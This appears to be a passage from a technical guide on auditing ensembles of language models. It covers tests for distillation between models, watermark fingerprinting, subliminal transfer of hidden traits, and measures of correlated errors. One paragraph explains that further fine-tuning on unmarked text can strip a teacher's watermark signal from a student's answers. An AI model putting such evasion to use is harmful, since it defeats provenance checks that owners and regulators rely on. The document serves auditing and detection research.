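With the same features, the classifier separated ordinary pairs within the Llama line only 61% to 72% of the time, so it told these students from their teachers more easily than it told one Llama model from another. Yet Nvidia made both Minitron models by cutting down the teacher and retraining what remained on the teacher's outputs. The pair that the classifier separated almost perfectly therefore shares pretrained weights as well as a distillation link, and is about as closely related as two different models can be.

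A classifier can tell two models apart by any reliable difference, even one that doesn't affect whether their answers are right. For the Mistral pair, features such as length, layout and punctuation were enough for 99.3% accuracy. If a student model repeated all of its teacher's wrong answers but always added a bulleted summary, a classifier could tell the two apart every time, and the ensemble would still count each of the teacher's errors twice.

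*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compares a student with its teacher before and after distillation, which is more informative. Distillation brought the student's answers closer in meaning to the teacher's and made the two harder to tell apart, although classifiers could still distinguish them to some extent. An auditor likewise needs to know whether a model is closer to the suspected teacher than it would have been without training on that teacher's outputs. The auditor doesn't have a version of the model trained without those outputs, so a test has to find a substitute.

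### DistillTrace

Huang and colleagues' own test, DistillTrace, uses unrelated models as the substitute. It relies on the teacher giving high probabilities to text that resembles its own, and works as follows:

1. Choose prompts close to the tasks that the student may have learned from the teacher.
2. Collect the suspected student's answers, along with answers from several reference models that have no known link to the teacher.
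3. Use the teacher to score every answer. If the teacher gives a token the probability *p*, that token's score is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An answer's score is the average over its tokens.
4. For each prompt, subtract the average score of the reference answers from the student's score.
5. Rank these differences by size, ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks of the positive ones. The *p*-value is the chance of a total at least this large if the student's answers suit the teacher no better than the references' answers do. (This is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.)

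The subtraction in step 4 corrects for easy tasks. Suppose a student's answer to a simple sum scores 5.1 and the reference models' answers average 5.0. The teacher gives every model's answer a high probability, so the difference is only 0.1. On a harder prompt, the student might score 2.6 against an average of 2.1. That difference of 0.5 is better evidence of distillation, even though the score is lower. The subtraction also cancels the effect of shared training data, provided that the reference models learned from it too.

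To test DistillTrace, Huang and colleagues distilled four teachers into four smaller models using four datasets, producing 64 students, one for each combination. With 200 prompts and a false-positive rate of 1%, DistillTrace detected 33% of the students using four reference models and 27% using one. It detected almost none with fewer than 50 prompts, but running 200 cost only about $0.57 at commercial prices.

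Those rates are for students answering under ordinary conditions. The detection rate fell to 12% when the researchers changed the students' system prompt. It was 18.5% when the students could retrieve documents, and 10% when the sampling settings changed. Commercial endpoints often differ in all three respects.

The results also may not carry over to an ensemble of text models, because all 64 students were multimodal and some came from the same product line as their teacher, such as Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. Access may be a bigger obstacle. The test needs only answers from the suspected student, but it needs the teacher to score text that other models wrote, and many commercial endpoints return no scores or score only their own output. The auditor may therefore be able to test open teachers but not the closed ones that developers most want to copy.

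The *p*-value can also be misleading. Its cut-off limits how often chance alone makes a student look close to the teacher, but a model may be closer than the references for other reasons, such as a common teacher or a similar style of post-training. The auditor should therefore set the cut-off using pairs of models known to be unrelated. Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Either member of a pair could be the teacher, so an ensemble of five needs 20 tests. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%.

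#### What a clean result is worth

With a prior of 20%, the probability formula from the confidence floor gives the risk that a pair has a distillation link after DistillTrace finds none:

(0.2 × 0.67) / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 14.5%.

The test has removed only about a quarter of the risk. At the 10% detection rate for changed sampling settings, the risk falls to 18.5%. If the auditor takes the advisory seriously and starts from 50% for a pair it names, a clean result at the full 33% detection rate still leaves the risk at 40%.

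A positive result is far more informative. It raises a 20% prior probability of distillation to 89% if the 1% false-positive rate holds for the auditor's models. DistillTrace can therefore justify treating two members as related, but it can't rule out a relationship.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* instead uses an earlier checkpoint of the suspected student as the substitute. The auditor collects answers from each candidate teacher and calculates how much more probable they are under the student than under the earlier checkpoint. If a developer trained the student on one candidate's outputs, that candidate's answers should show the largest increase in probability.

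In a controlled experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the right teacher. The method ranked the true teacher first among four candidates for all 19 students distilled for the study. Some candidate always ranks first, even if none of them taught the student, so the researchers concluded that there was a teacher only when the top candidate led the second by more than a threshold.

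That threshold worked fairly well when the data used to set it included other students of the same teachers. It detected 13 of the 19 students and produced no false positives when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. It detected all 12 students of two reasoning models, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B.

The threshold was much less reliable for a teacher absent from calibration. Accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates, the method wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in five of 19 cases. The tests on public models also provide little evidence about new teachers, because all seven students had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

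The auditor also needs output probabilities from both versions of the student, which mostly limits the method to open models. It can provide useful leads there, as with Alibaba's QwQ models. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in between. R1's answers gained more probability between the two QwQ versions than any other candidate's, which raises the possibility that Alibaba used them to train QwQ-32B. The researchers call the finding preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another.

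*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports better figures for a method that needs only text. The method trains a stand-in mixture-of-experts model on each model's answers, then compares which sub-networks the two stand-ins use. It was 100% accurate with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, but the students in that test were all checkpoints of one small model, OLMoE-1B-7B, so the result doesn't establish a detection rate for other pairs.

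### Marks that the teacher's owner plants

The owner of a teacher model can make distillation much easier to detect by marking the model's outputs in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing kind of watermark. At each step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a random half of the vocabulary, the "green list", and the teacher chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same bias.

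The simplest watermark favours all green tokens equally. Antidistillation fingerprinting favours the ones that should shift a student the most. It uses a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student, and adjusts the teacher's preference for each token in proportion to

*q* · (*I* − *L*),

where *q* is the proxy's probability for that token, *I* is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest, and *L* is the proxy's total probability for the green list. Likely green tokens get the largest boost, and unlikely ones hardly change. At the same accuracy on school mathematics problems, this strengthened the evidence from a *p*-value of 0.09 to one of 0.01.

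To test a suspect, the owner gives it *n* different contexts and records the share *g* of its next tokens that are green. A model that never saw the marked text should choose green tokens half the time. The *p*-value is at most

exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²).

If 53% of the tokens are green, the probability of a share that high arising by chance is at most 0.17 with 1,000 contexts, which proves nothing, and at most about 0.0001 with 5,000. These limits on false alarms are guaranteed, because only the marked text could make a model favour lists drawn from a secret key.

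Xu and colleagues found that the signal weakens when only part of the student's training data carries the mark. Because marking lowers quality somewhat, they expect owners to use it only on requests that look suspicious. Students may therefore often learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked data, which makes detection less certain.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) used a more sensitive detector to measure how much this matters. The detector calculates which changes to a fixed probe model would make the suspect's answers more likely, then does the same for teacher outputs marked with the true key and with each of 999 decoy keys. If the changes for the true key match the suspect's better than those for every decoy, the *p*-value is 0.001.

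The Meta researchers trained 1,200 student models on watermarked mathematical reasoning for each watermark setting. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older detector found 29% and 1.3%, respectively. With the three-token setting, the new method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked, but it detected over 90% of students at a 1% false-positive rate once that share reached 75%.

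A developer could also hide the signal without knowing the key. After further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text, the detection rate from answers alone fell to about 1%, although the mark was still detectable in the weights. The detector also rarely identified student models trained on mathematics when it examined their code or conversation.

These methods require the owner's key, so a buyer can't run them alone. They also miss any student model that learned from unmarked text. Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text on 14 August 2026 in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and said that other large developers would introduce their own. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a month earlier, so if it did train K3 on Claude's answers, those answers probably carried no watermark, and a negative test wouldn't rule out distillation.

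Distillation may be easier to detect in later student models, because Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID, one of the schemes on which the Meta detector worked. Access to Anthropic's detector is still limited, though. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, independent researchers and certain other organisations, and warns that a missing mark doesn't show that Claude had no part in a text. Anthropic offers the tool for checking passages, not models, so a buyer who suspects distillation would have to ask for a separate test.

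### When a model gives another model's name

Models sometimes identify themselves as a competitor's product. *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a shared conversation in which Kimi answered "I'm Claude", and mentions similar cases with DeepSeek and Qwen models. This is weak evidence of distillation because the answer could have other causes. The endpoint may have forwarded the question to Claude, hidden instructions may have changed the model's name, or the model may have learned from web pages where people had posted conversations with Claude.

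The first explanation is the most urgent to check in an ensemble, because it would mean the endpoint and a genuine Claude member are the same model. An auditor who sees the wrong name should therefore repeat the question in fresh conversations and run an identity test on the endpoint before looking for distillation. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can easily remove a teacher's name from training data.

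Unusual characters are a slightly better clue. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* tests whether their students do the same. All four students of o1 did, with scores from 0.057 to 0.073. Three Gemma models that should have had no such teacher also scored significantly above zero, the highest at 0.037. The two groups' scores don't overlap in this small sample, but the researchers treat unusual characters as a cue rather than proof.

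### One teacher, a common teacher or the same web pages

If members A and B give suspiciously similar answers, B may have learned from A, both may have learned from a third model, or both may have trained on web pages that contained model outputs. The published tests concentrate on the first case, so how they would perform in the other two is partly inference.

DistillTrace can't reliably tell whether one model learned from the other or both learned from a third. Two students of the same teacher resemble each other more than they resemble the references, so A may give B's answers high scores even though neither learned from the other. Comparing each model with its own earlier checkpoint works better if the common teacher is among the candidates, because the teacher's answers should then gain more in score than the other member's. If the teacher is missing, the method may name the wrong one.

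Planted marks separate the two cases most clearly. If B's answers carry the mark of A's owner, B trained on A's text. If A and B both carry the mark of a third model, they have a common teacher. But a mark doesn't show how the text reached the developer, who may have bought it from a supplier without knowing its source.

The influence of old model outputs on the web is harder to isolate, because nearly every recent model may have learned from some of them. Reference models from the same period help because they probably trained on similar pages, so the subtraction removes what they share with the models being tested. Watermark tests will probably rarely detect such text, because they perform poorly when marked text makes up a tenth or less of the training data. None of these methods can show that two models are free of this influence.

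The buyer's best response depends on the cause. If B learned from A, replacing B with a model from another teacher may solve the problem. If the cause is text that every developer has collected, another vendor's model will probably have the same problem. A developer's record of which models generated its training data can settle the first two cases without any test, so the auditor should ask for that record first.

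### Hidden traits and where to look first

Removing a teacher's visible mistakes from the training data might not stop all of its tendencies from reaching the student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described how a student can pick up a teacher's tendencies from unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to prefer something, such as cats, and have it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student on the numbers without showing it the instruction, then ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

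Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between models with a shared starting point. This is probably because learning to imitate the teacher's numbers pushes the student's weights in the same direction that the trait pushed the teacher's. That change has the same effect in both models only if their weights correspond.

Later work makes the boundary less clear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and pairs with different architectures. In contrast, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and vanished when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on details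 such as whether the system prompt was the same in training and testing.

Looking for a single trait can also miss part of the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with one favourite colour could make a student favour other colours as well. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that a preference a student learned from number sequences could even change the pictures made by an image generator that used the student to interpret prompts. They could identify nearly every student's trait from its weights, but an auditor of a closed model can't inspect the weights.

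These four studies measured preferences, not wrong answers to factual questions, so they don't show how many shared errors the effect would cause in an ensemble. They do support checking for shared weights first, because two models with a common base and a distillation link may share tendencies that no inspection of the training text would reveal. Tests for shared weights are also the most reliable ones available. Different bases make these hidden shared tendencies less likely but don't rule them out, and a student with a different base can still learn mistakes that are visible in its teacher's answers.

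The auditor next tests pairs from different families with a documented or alleged link, starting with those that have a closed teacher whose owner is willing to run a watermark test. For the remaining pairs, the auditor can run whichever tests the available access allows. If the tests find no link but there is no credible training record, the verdict on distillation should be "undecided" rather than "no relation found".

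## Measure whether the members fail together

An auditor can use tests for kinship to look for a reason why two models might make the same mistakes. The auditor can also check for shared mistakes directly, by giving every member the same questions and comparing which ones each gets wrong. This requires questions that resemble the ensemble's real work and have answers the auditor can trust, but it doesn't require weights, a reference library or help from the vendor.

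### A worked example

Suppose models A and B answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model misses 20 questions, including 12 that both miss. On nine of those 12, they choose the same wrong option.

At least one model is wrong on 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 questions, and the two share a wrong answer on 9 of those 28, or 32%. This measure leaves out the questions that both get right because including them would make any two accurate models look alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses this measure and shows that it is the product of two simpler ones. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, which here is 12/28, or 43%. The second is how often they give the same answer when both are wrong, which here is 9/12, or 75%.

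Some of this overlap would happen by chance. Two independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 4% of questions, and at least one is wrong on 36%. If two wrong answers match a third of the time, the expected share is (0.04 / 0.36) × 1/3, or 3.7%. The chance-corrected value is therefore

(0.321 − 0.037) / (1 − 0.037) = 0.30,

where 0 means no more shared errors than chance predicts and 1 means that every error is shared.

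The error correlation ignores which wrong answer each model gave. Both models are wrong on 12% of questions, where independence predicts 4%. Dividing the difference by √(0.2 × 0.8) for each model gives

(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.5.

On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the correlation between members' errors captures all of the overlap. On questions with more options, shared wrong answers matter more for a majority vote, because members that choose different wrong options can't form a wrong majority together.

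The one-third chance of a match assumes that models pick each wrong option equally often, which is rarely true. Tieman and Markou instead use the other models in their study to estimate how often wrong answers match by chance. If most models pick the same wrong option, this method attributes more of the matches on it to chance, even though those matches can still produce a wrong majority. The auditor should therefore also report the uncorrected 9/28.

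A hundred questions give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation in this example runs from about 0.29 to 0.71, and 1,000 questions with the same pattern would narrow it to between 0.43 and 0.57.

### The effective number of members

The error correlation also shows roughly how many independent models the ensemble is worth. If *n* members are each right with probability *p*, and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the share of members that are right has a variance of

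*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*,

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For *m* independent members it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

and this *m* is the effective number of members. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or 1.7. Ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 1/*r*, or 2.

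Measured values are similarly low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven vendors on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that its five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. For comparison, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked single models to rate the same items ten times and found the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The tasks differ, but using models from seven vendors seems to have added surprisingly little over asking one model repeatedly.

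The formula requires the correlation between errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* calculated its 11.7% floor on a majority vote's error from the correlation between hidden scores, which is usually larger. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured both correlations for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 0.53 for errors and 0.78 for hidden scores.

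Even the right correlation can mislead, because it describes only pairs. Suppose that three models answer four questions, with errors in one of two patterns:

| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both patterns, each model misses two questions and each pair misses one together, so every error correlation is zero and the effective number of members is three. But the majority vote is wrong on three questions in pattern 1 and one in pattern 2.

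Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models are all wrong at once. In practice, a standard statistical model fitted to those correlations gave too low an estimate. It predicted that all 67 models would miss the same mathematics problem 2.3% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The observed figure is imprecise because it is based on only 17 problems. An auditor who has the answers can count how often the majority is wrong and how often all members are wrong, and should report both alongside the effective number.

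### Adjusting for accuracy

Error correlations are harder to compare across pairs when the models in a pair differ in accuracy. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 60%, and the weaker model is wrong whenever the stronger one is. The weaker model can never correct the stronger one, yet their error correlation is only 0.41, because most of the weaker model's errors fall on questions the stronger one gets right. A correlation of 0.41 is the highest possible for these accuracies.

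*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) therefore divides the correlation by its maximum, which gives 1 for this pair. Ali tested ten open models in pairs on two sets of graduate-level science questions and a set of digital forensics tasks. The ordinary correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a pair gained from voting together, while the adjusted correlation explained 67% on the larger science set.

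Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy and also distinguish between different wrong answers. Their measure, CAPA, is

(*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is how often the two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. In the worked example, A and B agree on the 72 questions that both get right and on the nine shared wrong answers, so *c*ₒ is 0.81. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option on a third of the 4% that both missed, so *c*ₑ is 0.653. CAPA is therefore 0.45.

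The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as nearly identical, even though their top choices differ. Many closed endpoints don't return these probabilities, but the simpler calculation above works without them.

CAPA gives a higher value than the chance-corrected 0.30 for the same answers because it also counts right answers as agreement. No scale is standard, so a result such as "0.4" means little unless the auditor names the measure.

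### What makes errors more alike

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using two public leaderboards. The 60% agreement on wrong answers described earlier comes from one of them, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. On the other, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, agreement was 42%. Most of those questions had ten options, so guessing would have produced only 13% agreement, and every pair of models on that leaderboard exceeded that rate.

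They then estimated how much each characteristic contributed to agreement. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. The smaller leaderboard includes many closed models and lacks consistent information on architecture. There, agreement was only 2.2 points higher for two models from the same company, but 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

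Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a buyer who fills an ensemble with the best models from several vendors may get members that fail together. Part of the effect might come from faulty answer keys, though. If the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. An auditor should therefore check the answer key for any question that all members miss in the same way.

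The strangest pair on the smaller leaderboard is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which agree on 99.87% of the questions they both get wrong. Both models missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong options on only about four of those. Whatever the reason, adding one of them to an ensemble that already includes the other would contribute almost nothing.

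Other studies confirm that the vendor is a poor guide to which models fail together. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for the two same-vendor pairs and 0.39 for the rest. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different vendors, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each vendor reduced the effective number of members from 2.18 to 1.93. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models clustered by ability, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

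Choosing models from different product lines can reduce the correlation between their errors without much reducing the number of errors they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They read the judgements with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state. With one type of probe, pairing models from different product lines lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

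The reason is that two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong on a share of questions equal to

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term depends only on accuracy, and it made up about half of the shared errors in this study. A less correlated member can therefore produce just as many shared errors if it is less accurate. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a much wider spread than the averages showed, which is a good reason to measure the actual members.

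#### Code and forecasts

Errors also coincide when models write programs or make predictions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. If failures were independent, a program that fails 6 of 30 tests and another that fails 5 would share one failed test on average (6 × 5 / 30). In 66% of pairs, failures coincided significantly more often than chance would predict. Using a different model reduced shared failures more than changing the programming language did, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The researchers also inspected the faults by hand and found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying mistake.

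In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison may exaggerate how much the models have in common. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two cautious forecasters who always give probabilities near 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome determines nearly all of the error for both.

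### Whether voting still helps

A vote can still be useful when errors are correlated, but it often fails to beat the best member. The table adds results from *DFPE* (Cohen, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026), which combined ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Test | Source | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
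| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | Kohli | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | Kohli | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | Kohli | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | Kohli | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Cohen and colleagues | 10 | 70.8% | 72.4% |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Cohen and colleagues | 10 | 54.3% | 55.7% |
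| Entrance exams (AGIEval) | Cohen and colleagues | 10 | 50.2% | 48.4% |

Voting beats the best single model on three of the eight tests, by at most 1.6 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers, while a buyer has to choose one beforehand.

Correlated errors aren't the only reason for the poor results. In the Colombian study, the average model scored about 75%, so the vote was much better than a typical member. But it gave equal weight to models that scored as little as 58%. Ali shows why this can hurt accuracy. A question is a rescue if only the weaker model is right and a potential loss if only the stronger one is. Potential losses always outnumber rescues by the difference in accuracy. If the earlier pair with accuracies of 90% and 60% made independent errors, 6% of questions would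 be rescues and 36% would be potential losses. The weaker model's vote should therefore count for less, or not at all.

Weighting can't remove the correlation, however. Kohli estimates that the nine-model panel would have scored about 94% on MNLI if its members had erred independently, compared with the 72% it achieved. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four tests, apart from one unstable method that did better on one test and worse than a plain vote on another. The answer key here was the majority view of 100 people, and some questions are ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

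Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they seem. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were wrong on 29 of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would almost never all choose the same wrong answer.

For code, Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five programs completely solved 91% of problems, compared with 88% for a single program. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model, so using several models helps.

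A marked set of questions also shows how much choosing better among the answers could gain. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so better choices could add up to eight points to the best model's score. That gain can be hard to achieve. In Chen's test of 15 models on a mixture of subjects, the best model scored 92.3% and at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions. Chen tried four methods of predicting which model to trust for each question, and the best captured about 9% of the available gain, which was indistinguishable from no gain.

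### Predicting shared errors from unrelated answers

Marked questions can be expensive, so it would be useful to predict shared errors from unmarked answers. An obvious option is the embedding distance that auditors use to look for related models. Tieman and Markou compared it with a measure based on how well two models' answers compress together.

A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two answers have similar patterns, the program can use one to help compress the other. The method works as follows:

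1. Give the models the same 100 open-ended prompts, and collect repeated answers.
2. Take an answer from each of two models, *x* and *y*. Compress each separately and then both joined together, and call the compressed lengths *C*(*x*), *C*(*y*) and *C*(*xy*).
3. Calculate the compression distance, [*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)] / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).
4. Shuffle the bytes (roughly, the characters) in each answer and repeat the calculation, using 20 shuffles.
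5. For each prompt, fit a straight line that predicts the real distances from the shuffled ones across all pairs of models. The remainder is how much further apart a pair is than the line predicts.
6. Average the remainders over the prompts.

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes when joined, their distance is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. If the second answer were an exact copy of the first, joining them would add almost nothing to the compressed size, and the distance would be close to 0.

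The shuffled control is essential because, without it, pairs with a larger compression distance shared slightly more errors rather than fewer. Shuffling keeps an answer's length and mix of characters but destroys the order of the characters, so what remains after the correction reflects how the answer is put together.

Tieman and Markou call the corrected measure "inferred generative-process diversity", on the theory that models that produce answers in the same way will also fail in the same way. But the measure uses only finished text and doesn't reveal what happens inside a model, so "compression score" is a safer name.

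#### What the score predicts

The study covered 38 models, or 703 pairs. Tieman and Markou calculated each pair's compression score from the open-ended answers, then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks, including graduate-level science, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. They had each model answer each question five times and compared each pair's compression score with its chance-corrected rate of shared wrong answers.

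Pairs with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and the embedding distance between their answers, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.452. The result depends somewhat on the tools. The correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers adjusted for distances from two stronger embedding models, and also weakened with simpler compression programs. Removing each model's typical level from both measures strengthened it to −0.257.

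The relationship is real but modest. A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs, so many pairs with high scores will still share a lot of errors, and an auditor can't clear a particular pair because it has a high score.

The score is more useful for choosing among many possible ensembles. Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 sets of five models by how diverse their compression scores were, and compared the top 200 with sets of similarly accurate models. Majority votes by the selected sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for the others, a reduction of about a tenth. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and in the remaining cases no answer had a majority. A buyer choosing among a handful of candidates would probably gain less, because there would be far fewer combinations to choose from.

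The benefit also depended on the voting rule. When an answer needed four of the five votes, the selected sets left more questions unanswered but were no more reliable on those they answered.

#### What this means for embeddings

Embedding distance predicted shared errors weakly or not at all. With accuracy held constant, its average correlation with shared errors was −0.019 (confidence interval −0.108 to +0.070). The two stronger embedding models did only slightly better. With the compression score also held constant, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning, as measured by the original embedding model, shared if anything more wrong answers.

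An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a large embedding distance as evidence that two models err independently. Answers to open-ended prompts can differ in content, tone and emphasis while the models still make the same factual errors. The study used plain cosine distance, without subtracting the mean embedding of the answers to each prompt. A centred fingerprint might do better, but that would need testing. For the separate question of whether two models are related, a small distance is still a useful warning that they may be.

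Cohen and colleagues appear to offer evidence on the other side, because their method, DFPE, selects ensemble members by embedding and beat the best single model on all three of their tests. For each subject, it works in four steps:

1. Average the embeddings of each model's answers to a small set of marked questions, and group models with similar averages.
2. Discard the models with the lowest accuracy on those questions.
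3. Keep the most accurate remaining model from each group.
4. Take a vote in which more accurate models count for more.

DFPE scored 73.5% on MMLU, compared with 70.8% for the best single model. But a vote of all ten models weighted by accuracy already reached 73.1%. Removing the grouping step from DFPE lowered its score by 1.1 points, and in its most accurate setting the method kept an average of nine of the ten models. Most of the gain on MMLU must therefore come from something other than removing similar models.

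The difference is much larger on MMLU-Pro, where DFPE scored 71.4% and the weighted vote scored 58.2%. Cohen and colleagues tested the contribution of each step only on MMLU, so it is unclear whether the grouping explains this difference. Their fingerprints also come from the models' exam answers on the same subject, which may contain direct information about the models' mistakes. DFPE needs marked questions, and an auditor who has those can measure the shared errors directly.

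### When nobody knows the right answers

An auditor can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about claims that contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both when asked about them separately must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, the auditor can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is false.

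Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the auditor can prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent and the auditor can't distinguish them from correct ones.

In tests on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in the median pair accepted were false, depending on the dataset. The contradictions alone proved that 2% to 11% were false. A model that has learned to be consistent can pass this check while still being wrong, so a low result doesn't prove that the models share few errors. The check is most useful on the ensemble's live work, where it can reveal shared errors on subjects that the marked questions don't cover.

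### Errors alone, or kinship as well?

There is a good argument for testing only errors. A buyer wants members that correct one another, and ancestry matters only as a clue to whether they will. It isn't a very good clue, because the error correlations differ little between vendors and product lines. The error test also works on every closed endpoint and can be run without explaining why the models resemble each other.

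The main objection to this measurement is that it covers only the questions asked. If two members share a mistake that affects 2% of the ensemble's real questions, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no example of it. If the mistake concerns a subject that the sample leaves out, adding more questions of the same kind won't help. Overlap is also harder to estimate for very accurate models, because they make few errors to compare. Two models that are each wrong 2% of the time will each make only about 20 errors on 1,000 questions.

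The models may also have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training, which would hide errors they would make on new questions. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as probably leaked because all three models had been extremely confident and correct on them.

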